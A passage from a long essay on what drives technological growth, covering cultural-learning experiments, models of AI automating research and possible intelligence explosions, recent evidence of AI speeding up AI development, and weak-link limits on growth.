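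- Others adjusted four sliders that earned exactly what the same wheel would have earned, but nobody told them about a wheel.
- The rest used sliders whose payoffs the researchers had shuffled at random, so that one setting's payoff gave no clue to any other's.

Earnings rose over the generations in all three versions. With shuffled payoffs, earnings per attempt rose by about 1.3 pence each generation, out of a possible 40 pence. People can therefore improve a technique by trying things at random and keeping what works. But when the sliders followed a pattern, participants earned about 11 pence more per attempt.

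Much of this advantage was accidental, because beginners tend to set all four sliders to the same position, and a wheel with its weights arranged that way always rolls. So the researchers ran the experiment again with another 450 people, this time making one weight heavier and asking participants to make the wheel roll as slowly as possible. The advantage fell to about 4 pence and came mostly from the first three generations. After that, participants' rough ideas led them towards designs that often failed to roll.

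Overall, participants did no better when they could watch the wheel than when they used the unexplained sliders. This is some evidence against the claim that people have a special form of reasoning about physical objects, but it is consistent with the view that improvement comes from general cognitive capacity.

The shuffled version also made selection unusually easy because participants saw an exact payoff after every attempt, whereas a cook preparing cassava may get no useful feedback for years.

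Reasoning made a much larger difference in a game that required invention. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, gave players six materials to combine. Successful combinations produced tools, which players could use to make better tools, and it took at least eight discoveries to produce the first log for a totem pole. Derex and Boyd compared students with computer programs that chose combinations at random. Some played alone and others in groups of six whose members could see one another's discoveries. These were the average scores:

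| | Alone | In a group of six |
|---|---|---|
| Random programs | 51 | 99 |
| People | 181 | 1,461 |

Reasoning and sharing discoveries each raised the score far more when combined with the other. Sharing doubled the score for the random programs but multiplied it by eight for people. Reasoning multiplied the score by 3.5 for a player alone and by 15 for a group.

In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Boyd says the evidence still favours culture because the advantage of social learning grows as tasks get more complicated. That may be true when comparing people with people, but in the totem game one person alone did better than six random programs that shared everything. Derex and Boyd caution that familiar objects such as axes may have helped people guess, and that reasoning might matter less in tasks as hard to understand as building a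 kayak.

### How many people to copy, and which ones

In the same game, groups of three averaged 774 points, about half the score of groups of six. Learners also needed to know how others had made their tools, since groups of six who could see one another's tools but not the recipes scored only 654. The recipe matters less for simple objects. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* describes experiments with baskets in which teaching helped but was not essential, probably because people can often work out how someone made a simple object by looking at it.

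In 2014, Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues tested how the number of teachers affects skill. Students used unfamiliar software to recreate a picture, then left advice for the next generation. Some learned from one predecessor and others from five. After ten generations, the least skilled student with five teachers did better than the most skilled student with one. In a second experiment, an expert taught the first generation to tie climbing knots. Skill then declined, but less when learners had five teachers, which is close to what Henrich's formula predicts.

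More contact between people does not always lead to better technology. In a 2016 experiment, Derex and Boyd had players develop a virtual medicine by combining ingredients. Fully connected groups tended to settle on one line of development, while partly separated groups explored different lines and later combined them, which led to better medicines.

A method that is hard to learn can survive when people can choose whom to copy. In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (2022), Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues asked 3,450 people to work out the hidden order of six pictures by comparing two at a time, using as few comparisons as possible. The researchers ran 20 populations for 12 generations. In half of them, learners could see how well earlier players had done before choosing whom to learn from.

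Most people whose method was recognisable used either selection sort or gnome sort. Selection sort always makes the same 15 comparisons. Gnome sort uses the result of each comparison to choose the next and sometimes needs only five, but it is harder to explain and learn. Only 13 percent of people working alone used gnome sort. It came to dominate eight of the ten populations in which learners could see earlier players' scores, while selection sort came to dominate nine of the ten in which they could not.

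Learning was hard even for people who chose good teachers. Nearly two thirds of those who learned from a high performer did not become high performers themselves. The better method survived because so many people tried to learn it. Nobody could use gnome sort without following its conditional rule, so part of what the population preserved was a way of reasoning.

Critics have objected to comparing a chain of people with one person who gets only as much time as a single member. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural*, therefore had some of their 570 students play the totem game alone in four 25-minute sessions on different days. These lone players scored about 285 points more than the last members of four-person chains with the same total time. By the last session, the lone players needed 3.2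 minutes to rebuild their earlier tools, while people in chains needed 8.7 minutes to rebuild what they had inherited.

So learning inherited knowledge takes time, and it takes longer as the stock of knowledge grows. But no one lives long enough to do the work of a whole society alone. Thompson and colleagues also gave lone participants as much practice as four generations, and these participants still did worse than people who could choose their teachers. By contrast, participants in Derex's chains had only one predecessor to learn from.

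Larger groups also duplicated more work. In groups of two, about 45 percent of a player's combinations had not been tried by anyone else in the group, compared with 34 percent in groups of four. If everyone makes the same number of attempts, doubling the group therefore yields only about 50 percent more new combinations. That corresponds to a λ of about 0.6 in the idea production function, although new combinations are not necessarily useful.

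### Apes, monkeys and children

Species differ in mental ability much more than students do, so comparing them offers a stronger test. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. On questions about space, quantity and cause, children and chimpanzees both averaged 68 percent. On social tests, which included learning a solution by watching someone, children averaged 74 percent and chimpanzees 36 percent. This supports Boyd's view that social learning most distinguishes humans. But the testers were human, which may have favoured the children, and toddlers' reasoning about causes is far from fully developed.

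In 2012, Lewis Dean and colleagues studied accumulation directly with a three-stage puzzle box. Each stage built on the one before and gave a better reward. Only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage after 30 hours, and no capuchin monkey had reached it after 53. In five of eight groups of nursery-school children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. Children explained the box to one another, copied one another and gave away some of their rewards, and those who received more of this help got further. Some of the help was speech, a cognitive ability that the other species lack.

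Two experiments from 2024 suggest that the ability to copy is more widespread than this. Alice Bridges and colleagues trained a few bumblebees to open a two-step box that no bee had solved alone, and some untrained bees learned it from them. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues left a puzzle with chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary for three months, and none solved it. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, 14 others learned the solution. In both cases humans had to introduce the solution, which suggests that animal culture is limited by a shortage of useful new techniques as well as by poor copying.

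Derex (2026) notes in *Cumulative Culture* that the proposed animal examples lack sustained growth in complexity. He describes recent work that looks instead for open-endedness, the capacity to keep producing new and increasingly varied things. Open-endedness may require more demanding abilities, such as setting new goals and reasoning by analogy.

### From wheels to science and industry

A wheel on a fixed track has a best possible design, so experiments with it cannot show how people get beyond a technology's limits. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* gives the example of chimpanzees that make spears by biting sticks to sharpen them. Better biting would improve the spear only up to a point, because biting crushes and dampens the wood. Further progress would require a different way of working the wood, and randomly varying the bites and keeping the best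 would never lead to one.

Laboratory tasks are also much simpler than making real tools. Högberg and colleagues point out that their participants worked through a computer and often did not notice the physical wheel in front of them. They had no materials to collect, no lifelong experience of the technique and no risk of going hungry. These differences could make reasoning look more or less important than it is. People might learn things from physical practice that they cannot learn from sliders, but real feedback is slower and less reliable than a number on a screen.

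The Lille experiment does not show that theory contributes little to science, because its theories came from students who had made five attempts at an unfamiliar task and had fewer than 340 characters to explain it. Scientists can compare rival theories, measure the quantities in them and design experiments to find out which is wrong. To put the wheel online, Saral and colleagues used equations for its motion to simulate its performance on a computer. This let them identify the best design without trial and error.

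Understanding may matter most when circumstances change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people who know why a technique works can adapt it when a material runs out or a tool has to do a new job, while copying alone may work only as long as conditions stay the same. Researchers could test this by switching the goal halfway through a chain from building a fast wheel to building a slow one. If participants who inherited explanations adapted sooner than those who inherited only designs, that would show a benefit of understanding that experiments with a fixed goal don't detect.

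## Growth models in which machines do the research

People do the research in all the growth models described so far, and the supply of people grows slowly. World population has never grown by much more than 2 percent a year, and it takes more than twenty years to raise and train a researcher. Machines that could do research would escape both limits. An economy can build more computers out of what it produces, and better software gets more research out of the same computers. Research input R would then depend on output and on technology A, and more research would in turn help raise both.

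Research software also makes it harder to separate accumulated technology from general intelligence as explanations of growth, because it is part of the accumulated technology but also does some of the reasoning in research. In Kremer's model, by contrast, technology raises research input only indirectly, by supporting more people.

### Automating research one task at a time

The usual starting point is *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. The paper treats AI as the latest stage in at least 200 years of automation, and applies the same idea to research. Research consists of many tasks, such as finding data, solving equations and sequencing genomes. Machines do some of them, and researchers do the rest.

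The effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below one, every task is essential. Aghion and colleagues think this is the natural case, partly because if σ were above one, researchers would be dispensable, and accumulating machines could make growth explode without further automation.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and plentiful machines take over half of the research tasks. The researchers all move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as many people. The abundant machine work also makes up for some of the shortage of human work, so research input rises fourfold. If σ were zero, it would only double. The gain happens once, and growth then returns to its old rate, as it does after a one-time increase in the number of researchers. With β at 3 and λ at 1, technology ends up 59 percent better than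 it would have been.

If automation continues, the effect lasts. Let m be the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and n the growth rate of the number of researchers. With λ at 1, technology grows in the long run at

g = (n + m/(1−σ)) / β

With σ at 0.5 and β at 3, automating 1.5 percent of the remaining tasks each year sustains 1 percent growth with no increase in the number of researchers. Without automation, the same growth would require the number of researchers to grow by 3 percent a year. A fixed group of people can sustain growth because they concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. Growth in this case is steady and does not explode.

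### When machines do every task

The model behaves quite differently if machines can do all the research. Research then depends on effective compute, measured as the number of researchers it could replace, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Z denotes a fixed stock of computers.

1. Better technology makes the software more efficient. If a 1 percent improvement in technology raises efficiency by η percent, research input is R = cZA^η, where c is a constant.
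2. Putting this into the idea production function gives dA/dt = δ(cZ)^λ A^(1+λη−β).
3. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ(cZ)^λ A^(λη−β).
4. If λη is greater than β, growth speeds up as technology improves. If they are equal, growth is steady, and if λη is smaller, growth slows down.

The ratio λη/β is the return to research. It plays the same role as k in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor, and the threshold is again 1. If β is 1 and the return is 1.2, the growth rate is proportional to A^0.2. Each doubling of technology then multiplies the growth rate by 1.15, so the next doubling takes 13 percent less time. If the return is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

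| Return | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for the first ten doublings | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 42 months | 20 years | No end |
| 1 | 12 months | 10 years | No end |
| 1.2 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |

In this model, technology eventually doubles ten times, becoming about a thousand times better, whatever the return. The return determines whether this takes 6 years or 20.

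The infinity in the last row is an artefact of assuming that improvement is continuous. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that AI systems improve in steps, because each new one has to be designed and trained. He calls the time from one system to the next the generation time. If it cannot fall below some minimum, technology cannot become infinite by any finite date, however large the improvement in each step. If the generation time falls to a minimum of three months, and each model is twice as good as the last, technology settles into exponential growth, improving sixteenfold a year.

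Ord thinks a plausible path has several phases. Growth would start at the speed of human research and accelerate as machines take over and the generation time falls. It would then continue at a steady machine speed until the technology approaches some limit and levels off. Growth would be speeding up in only one of these phases, but a model that predicts infinity may still describe that phase well.

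β may differ between machines and people. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two reasons why ideas get harder to find. One is that each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can contribute anything new. This might hardly slow a machine that could absorb far more of what is already known. The other is that researchers have already found the easiest ideas. Aghion and colleagues compare this to fishing, where AI may be a better fisherman but "would not change what is in the pond". Estimates of β from human research combine both effects, so they may be too high for machines, but nobody knows by how much.

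### Loops through the rest of the economy

If the stock of computers is fixed, only better software can add to research input, but an economy can also use its output to build more machines. In one example in Aghion and colleagues' paper, machines do all the research but people still make the goods. Output then becomes infinite in finite time only if β is below 1, whereas Jones estimates β at about 3 for the United States.

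Automating the production of goods makes the condition easier to meet. Let p be the share of tasks in making goods that machines do, and q the share of tasks in research. If σ is exactly 1 and a 1 percent improvement in technology directly raises output by 1 percent, growth explodes when

q > β(1 − p)

A 1 percent improvement in technology raises output by 1/(1−p) percent once investment has caught up, because some of the extra output becomes machines that produce still more. A 1 percent increase in machines in turn raises technology by q/β percent. Growth explodes if the product of these two effects is greater than 1. With β at 3 and p at one third, roughly today's weight of capital, q would have to exceed 2, which is impossible. If machines did 90 percent of the tasks in making goods, they would need to do only 30 percent of research. (The published proof contained a wrong step. Trammell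 noticed it and supplied a correct proof, and Jones's annotated copy of the paper also links to one by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.)

This result requires σ to be at least 1. If σ is lower, automating any fixed share of tasks is not enough, because the remaining human tasks limit growth.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine technological and economic feedback loops in one model with several sectors. In the technological loop, advances in one research field speed up research in another. Better software makes AI researchers more productive, they design better chips, and better chips run more AI researchers. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

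The sum can pass the threshold even when no single part does. Suppose that each doubling of AI research effort yields 0.8 of a doubling in software efficiency and 0.3 of a doubling in chip performance. With the software gain alone, progress would slow down. But effective compute is the product of software efficiency and computing power, so it rises by 1.1 doublings, and progress accelerates. Any extra computers bought with the higher output add to this.

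Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. They find that full automation of software research, with only 5 percent automation elsewhere, leads to a mathematical singularity within six years. That small contribution from other sectors can matter if software research is already close to the threshold. They also find that tasks machines cannot yet do don't change the result if automation advances fast enough.

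The six years start when software research is automated, not today. Ord's objection to infinities applies here too, and the simulation would probably first go wrong in the slower steps of the loop. By Bloom and colleagues' figures for computer chips, with β at about 0.2, the return on automated chip research could be as high as 5. But Ord estimates that some improvements to chips, such as replacing the current method of printing their circuits, would take decades, whereas improving how AI models are trained takes months. The model is also semi-endogenous, and the speed limit on each product that Trammell proposed for second-wave models would slow the explosion.

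Aghion and colleagues also describe a problem with incentives. Machines might do the first step of each innovation almost instantly while people still have to do the second. If new products replace one another so quickly that nobody profits for long, people have no reason to do their step. Growth could then taper off because the machines are so fast. The problem would matter less inside a company that does all the steps itself.

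### Why more copies may not be enough

All these models assume that more researchers can make up for less capable ones, so ten thousand weak AI researchers are as good as a hundred who are each a hundred times as productive. The economist Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Kasparov's win over a team of thousands of weaker chess players is another reason to doubt it.

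Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a unit of computing power supplies on those tasks. The research tasks are complements, with σ below one. People do the tasks that AI cannot, and computing power is divided among the tasks that AI can do.

The next table applies his formula to 100 human researchers, with σ set to 0.5. It shows total research input as the equivalent number of human researchers.

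| Researchers the AI could replace | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 364 | 1,099 | 1,100 |
| 10,000 | 396 | 5,525 | 10,100 |
| 100,000 | 400 | 9,251 | 92,584 |

Efficiency increases down each column, and capability increases along each row. If AI can do only half the tasks, a hundredfold increase in AI labour raises research input by just 10 percent, because the tasks left to humans limit the total. With AI labour equal to 1,000 people, going from 90 to 99 percent of tasks adds almost nothing, because the same computing power is spread over more tasks. Research input becomes very large only when efficiency and capability both rise.

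A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with fixed hardware and a fixed number of human researchers. In this model it requires two conditions:

- efficiency: λη > β
- capability: λμ > (1−σ)β

Here μ is the percentage by which the share of tasks left to people shrinks when technology improves by 1 percent. The efficiency condition is the same as under full automation. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth in Jones's model, because they enlarge a workforce of automated researchers that would otherwise stay fixed. The second condition ensures that the share of tasks only people can do shrinks fast enough. That share never reaches zero, so an explosion does not require full automation.

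The two conditions roughly correspond to the distinction made earlier in this dispute between how many minds there are and what each can do. The match isn't exact because an AI's improvement at a task it could already do counts as efficiency in the model. This still assumes that quantity can make up for quality within a single task, which Tadepalli considers easier to accept than the same assumption about research as a whole.

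### What recent data imply

Technology has no natural unit, so researchers cannot measure η, μ or β separately, but they can measure how fast each kind of progress has been compared with the growth of research effort. If efficiency has doubled more than once for each doubling of research effort, the efficiency return is above 1.

Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. Tadepalli uses this as the growth rate of research effort, and estimates that AI efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year. The efficiency return is the ratio of the logarithms of these two growth factors, 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. Each doubling of research effort has therefore made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of 2 needed.

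Capability was harder to measure because no public list shows which AI research tasks are automated. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has sorted its own research into 378 categories and rated how far each is automated, but has published only the totals. Tadepalli instead used the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The calculation combines four estimates.

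- Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023.
- Each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work still left to people. This comes from how working time is distributed over tasks of different lengths in METR's test suite.
- Better software, as opposed to more computing power for training, accounts for 46 percent of the growth in time horizons.
- σ is 0.61.

These figures imply a capability return of 3.45, with capability improving much faster than required. The second estimate may be the least reliable part of the calculation. It rests on 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours, while much of AI research takes weeks or months. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and clearly defined goals, which real research often lacks.

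Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from ranges that span the published evidence, 200,000 times.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only capability is sufficient | 37% |
| Only efficiency is sufficient | 7% |
| Neither is sufficient | 7% |

Tadepalli cautions that the 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion. It depends on how wide he made the ranges, and the evidence comes from a period when hardware and staff were both growing. A more robust finding is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 percent of draws. Learning efficiency's true growth rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning all the other inputs together.

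The estimates of efficiency growth disagree enormously. The last column divides each by the same growth in research effort.

| What was measured | Gain per year | Implied return |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, apart from cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed standard, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
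| Computing power needed to recognise images to a fixed standard | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Language model improvements that help equally at every scale | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

Tadepalli gives the first estimate half the weight because it is the only one that concerns running AI models rather than training them. That estimate covers a few open models over less than two years. The last estimate is so low because most of the improvements made between 2012 and 2023 saved more computing power in larger models. If the gains depended on models getting larger, past progress may be a poor guide to a period when hardware stays constant.

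An explosion at a return of 1.07 would also start very gradually. With β at 1 and machines doing nearly all the work, each doubling of technology would take about 5 percent less time than the last. If the first doubling took a year, infinitely many doublings would take 21 years, compared with less than 8 at a return of 1.2. Over the next decade, whether the return is above 1 may therefore matter less than how far it is from 1 and how fast progress already is.

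### Experiments, taste and full automation

Tadepalli's model uses computing power to run AI researchers. It leaves out the experiments for which AI companies also need computing power, although he calls them one of the biggest potential obstacles to an explosion. An AI with a hundred ideas for a better training method has to test them, and the most informative tests may be nearly as large as the AI models themselves.

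Counting computing power for experiments as part of research effort lowers the estimated efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.80. This computing power takes up about two thirds of research spending and has grown faster than staff numbers. With it included, total research effort has grown about 3.2-fold a year, so the same progress implies a lower return on that effort.

How much this matters in practice depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from data on AI companies and got opposite answers from two reasonable approaches. They estimated an elasticity of about 2.6 when they counted all the computing power used for research, which would mean that thinking and computing power substitute for each other easily. When they instead counted the number of experiments at the size of the largest models, the elasticity was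 about zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra computers.

Tadepalli's model also treats an AI's ability to choose research directions better than any person as only a gain in efficiency on a task people can already do, while some other forecasts make that ability the main cause of an explosion. Because the model always leaves some tasks for people, it cannot describe what would happen after full automation, which some experts expect within a few years.

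Ord's related criticism of the whole approach is that, when A measures efficiency, the models describe only a "labour explosion", a rapid increase in the number of AI researchers of a given ability. Making each researcher more intelligent would be another route to progress, so he sees the models as something of a lower bound. He says that an explosion of intelligence itself still needs a model. It lacks one partly because nobody has agreed on a scale for intelligence. Chess programs, for example, improve at a steady rate in rating points but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

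### Signs of acceleration

AI is already speeding up AI research to some extent, though people still direct it. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic, and published its conclusions in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

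NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the figure concerns well-specified tasks and that METR's researchers did not fully agree among themselves. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gives METR's overall range as roughly 1.3 to 3. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the details might show others how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but thought it hard to say by how much.

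Progress has also sped up before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On Epoch AI's index, the best scores began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. A new method can evidently double the pace of progress for a while, so METR's claim that AI caused the latest doubling depends on evidence from inside Anthropic that outsiders cannot check.

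This doubling is much smaller than the gain the staff reported. Those using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, though people may be bad at judging this. In July, a METR (2026) note by Thomas Kwa gave a more cautious estimate, based on an eightfold rise in the amount of code Anthropic produced. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and coding and other work can partly replace each other (σ = 1), an eightfold rise makes them 8^0.5, or 2.8, times as productive. The figure falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI mostly speeds up the less important code, and it could be lower still if AI simply writes longer programs.

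The missing experiments could explain much of the gap. If labour has a weight of one third in research, matching its share of research spending, making researchers 12 times as productive raises research input by a factor of 12^(1/3), or 2.3, and making them 2.8 times as productive raises it by a factor of 1.4. The observed acceleration of 1.9 is between the two. This check is rough, because the staff were describing the newest model, while the 1.9 is an average over a year in which AI was improving. But it shows how a large gain in thinking can produce a much smaller gain in progress.

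A doubling does not show whether the return is above or below 1. In either case, research input jumps and growth speeds up when AI begins to help, as in the example of a tenfold rise in researcher ability. The return determines whether growth then keeps accelerating or slows again. Anthropic's staff and computers have also kept increasing, so its experience so far cannot be a software intelligence explosion in Tadepalli's sense, though it could be the beginning of one. Ord argues that measurements over any limited period cannot show whether growth will keep accelerating, because that depends on how the returns behave later.

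## What limits growth when thinking becomes cheap

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and the wider economy also needs factories, energy, building permits and customers. Cheap machine thinking could speed up growth enormously if thinking is the main constraint, but if it is one of many, growth would speed up only until another constraint limited it. Almost everyone accepts that other constraints exist, but people disagree about how much they limit growth and how soon machines could ease them too.

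### Weak links

A weak link is an essential task that improves slowly and so limits total output, however good the other tasks become. Suppose production takes ten equally important tasks and σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.5. Output is then calculated in the same way as average speed over a journey with ten stages of equal distance. If nine stages become instantaneous and the tenth takes as long as before, the journey takes a tenth of the time. Average speed rises tenfold and can rise further only if the tenth stage gets faster. Similarly, making nine of the ten tasks unlimited raises output at most tenfold.

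The people who used to do those nine tasks can help with the last one. If they all move and are equally good at it, the last task gets ten times as much labour, and output rises 100-fold. In general, if a share s of tasks becomes unlimited, output can rise to at most (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)) times its starting level when workers stay where they are, and (1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ)) times when they move. The table shows these maximum multiples.

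| Tasks made unlimited | σ = 0.3, workers stay | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.5, workers stay | σ = 0.5, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 720 | 100 | 10,000 |

Some of these ceilings are very high. An economy that became 100 times richer over 20 years would grow by 26 percent a year. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that checking the machines' work would be the ultimate weak link, and that even 1 percent of essential human oversight would hold back a singularity. The paper is right that this would prevent infinite output, but the last row of the table shows that output could still grow a great deal first.

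Weak links also make it easier to reduce output than to raise it. With ten tasks and σ at 0.5, making one task ten times better raises output by 10 percent, while making it ten times worse cuts output by nearly half. Jones concludes that weak links may slow the benefits of AI but speed up its risks.

Spending on computers suggests that weak links are real. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the share of US business income going to computers peaked at about 4.3 percent around 2000 and has since fallen to 3 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share would have risen as computing got cheaper. AI might substitute for people better than earlier computers did, in which case this history would understate σ.

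Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, based on a review of many estimates. With that value, they calculate that unlimited software would raise US output by less than 2 percent. Making all cognitive work unlimited, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by less than 20 percent. For the second estimate, they assume that displaced office workers do no other work. If those workers doubled the labour available for the remaining human tasks, the gain would be nearly 50 percent. These estimates exclude any effect of unlimited thinking on research, which could also improve the other tasks.

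### What past automation contributed

In Jones and Tonetti's model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever costs less. A task moves to machines when the two costs are equal, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than the person would have.

To find out how many tasks had shifted from people to machines, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry that people could in principle do, then estimate how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. Its answers imply that machines did 33 percent of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over an average of 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. By this count, people now do about a fifth of the tasks but still earn 58 percent of the income, as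 one would expect if those tasks are weak links.

The growth accounting then takes four steps.

1. Output per unit of labour, adjusted for labour's changing share of income, grew by 2.3 percent a year.
2. Automation concentrates workers on fewer tasks, which raises this figure by the automation rate divided by 1−σ. With 1.7 percent and a σ of 0.3, that is 2.4 points.
3. This leaves about −0.1 percent a year for people getting better at a given task and for all other sources of growth.
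4. TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year, so the faster improvement of machines must account for about 1.3 points. Machines earned about 35 percent of income over the period, so they must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people.

Strictly, 3.6 points is a minimum. The figure also depends on the assumption that the tasks machines take over have high labour costs on average. Jones and Tonetti think this is reasonable because work that is hard for people, such as long calculations, is often easy for machines.

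They then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no more tasks. At least 87 percent of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that almost no income went to them, and growth would have depended on the two thirds of tasks that people were hardly getting better at.

The weak point is ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate. ChatGPT has to estimate, for example, how automated the management of a car factory was in 1957, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. When Jones and Tonetti halve the rate, the machines' advantage drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the part left for people and other sources rises from −0.1 to 1.1 points. Nearly all TFP growth would then come from people and other sources, which contributed almost nothing under the original estimate.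 In their January draft, which put the machines' advantage at 5 points or more, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

If the estimate is roughly right, accumulated technology was the immediate source of most TFP growth. Official TFP figures already exclude the gains from more schooling, so the estimate doesn't show that education did nothing. Jones and Tonetti doubt that today's college graduates, without computers, are much better at inverting matrices or writing essays than graduates were in 1950. Migration provides separate evidence. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), people who move to the United States from poor countries immediately close at least 40 percent of the wage gap with Americans, even though their own abilities cannot have changed much during the move.

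Neither finding establishes what the underlying driver was. The machines improved because people did research, and the accounting would be the same whether smarter researchers would have improved them much faster or hardly any faster.

### Two simulations of the future

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of output pays for research, which produces new ideas that improve the machines. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. Research difficulty, β, is 3.

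In the slow simulation, machines keep improving relative to people at the same rate as in the past. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent. In the fast simulation, machines everywhere improve relative to people as quickly as they have in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Jones presented higher figures in May 2026, with growth reaching 13 percent by 2040.

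In the fast simulation, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In the slow simulation, growth is almost the same for 75 years whether machines will eventually do every task or 3 percent of tasks will always need a person. After that, growth explodes in the first case and falls to 0.5 percent a year in the second, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. Growth statistics for the next few decades could therefore look the same in both cases.

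The second step of the growth accounting gives a rough idea of how fast automation would have to be for explosive growth. If machines perform their tasks in abundance, output per worker grows at about the automation rate divided by 1−σ. At the measured rate, machines take over half of the remaining human tasks every 41 years, which gives growth of 2.4 percent a year when σ is 0.3. If they took over half of the remaining tasks every ten years, growth would be about 10 percent, and if they did so every five years, about 20 percent. Tadepalli's capability condition for AI research similarly requires the share of tasks only people can do to shrink fast enough.

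Economists disagree a great deal about how much AI will raise productivity, even over the next decade. As *Some Simple Economics of AGI* reports, Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise TFP by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, and by less than 0.53 percent once he allows for tasks that are hard to learn. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and arrived at about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much.

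### Superhuman computers and ordinary growth

Concrete examples support the case for many constraints on growth, even without a formal model. Scientific instruments, mines, engines, power stations and telephone networks all limit what people can build next, and the newest tools help to make their successors. If combustion engines or telecommunications had vanished from the world of 1950, growth would have turned negative until people rebuilt them, even with every brain intact. On this view, technology has been improving itself for centuries across thousands of tools, and better thinking eases only one of many constraints.

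The thought experiment also works in reverse. If every engineer had vanished in 1950, growth would have collapsed too, and nobody could have rebuilt the tools. Removing something necessary doesn't show how much we would gain from having more of it.

Growth rates are a better test. Computers overtook people at arithmetic and memory long ago, and have since overtaken them at many other mental tasks. If thinking were the main constraint, this should have raised growth, but the world economy's growth rate fell from more than 5 percent a year in the 1960s to about 3 percent in the 2010s. Slower population growth explains part of that decline, but income per person also grew more slowly.

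US growth is no longer falling. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives these average growth rates for output per hour outside farming:

| Period | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| 1947 to mid-2026 | 2.1% |
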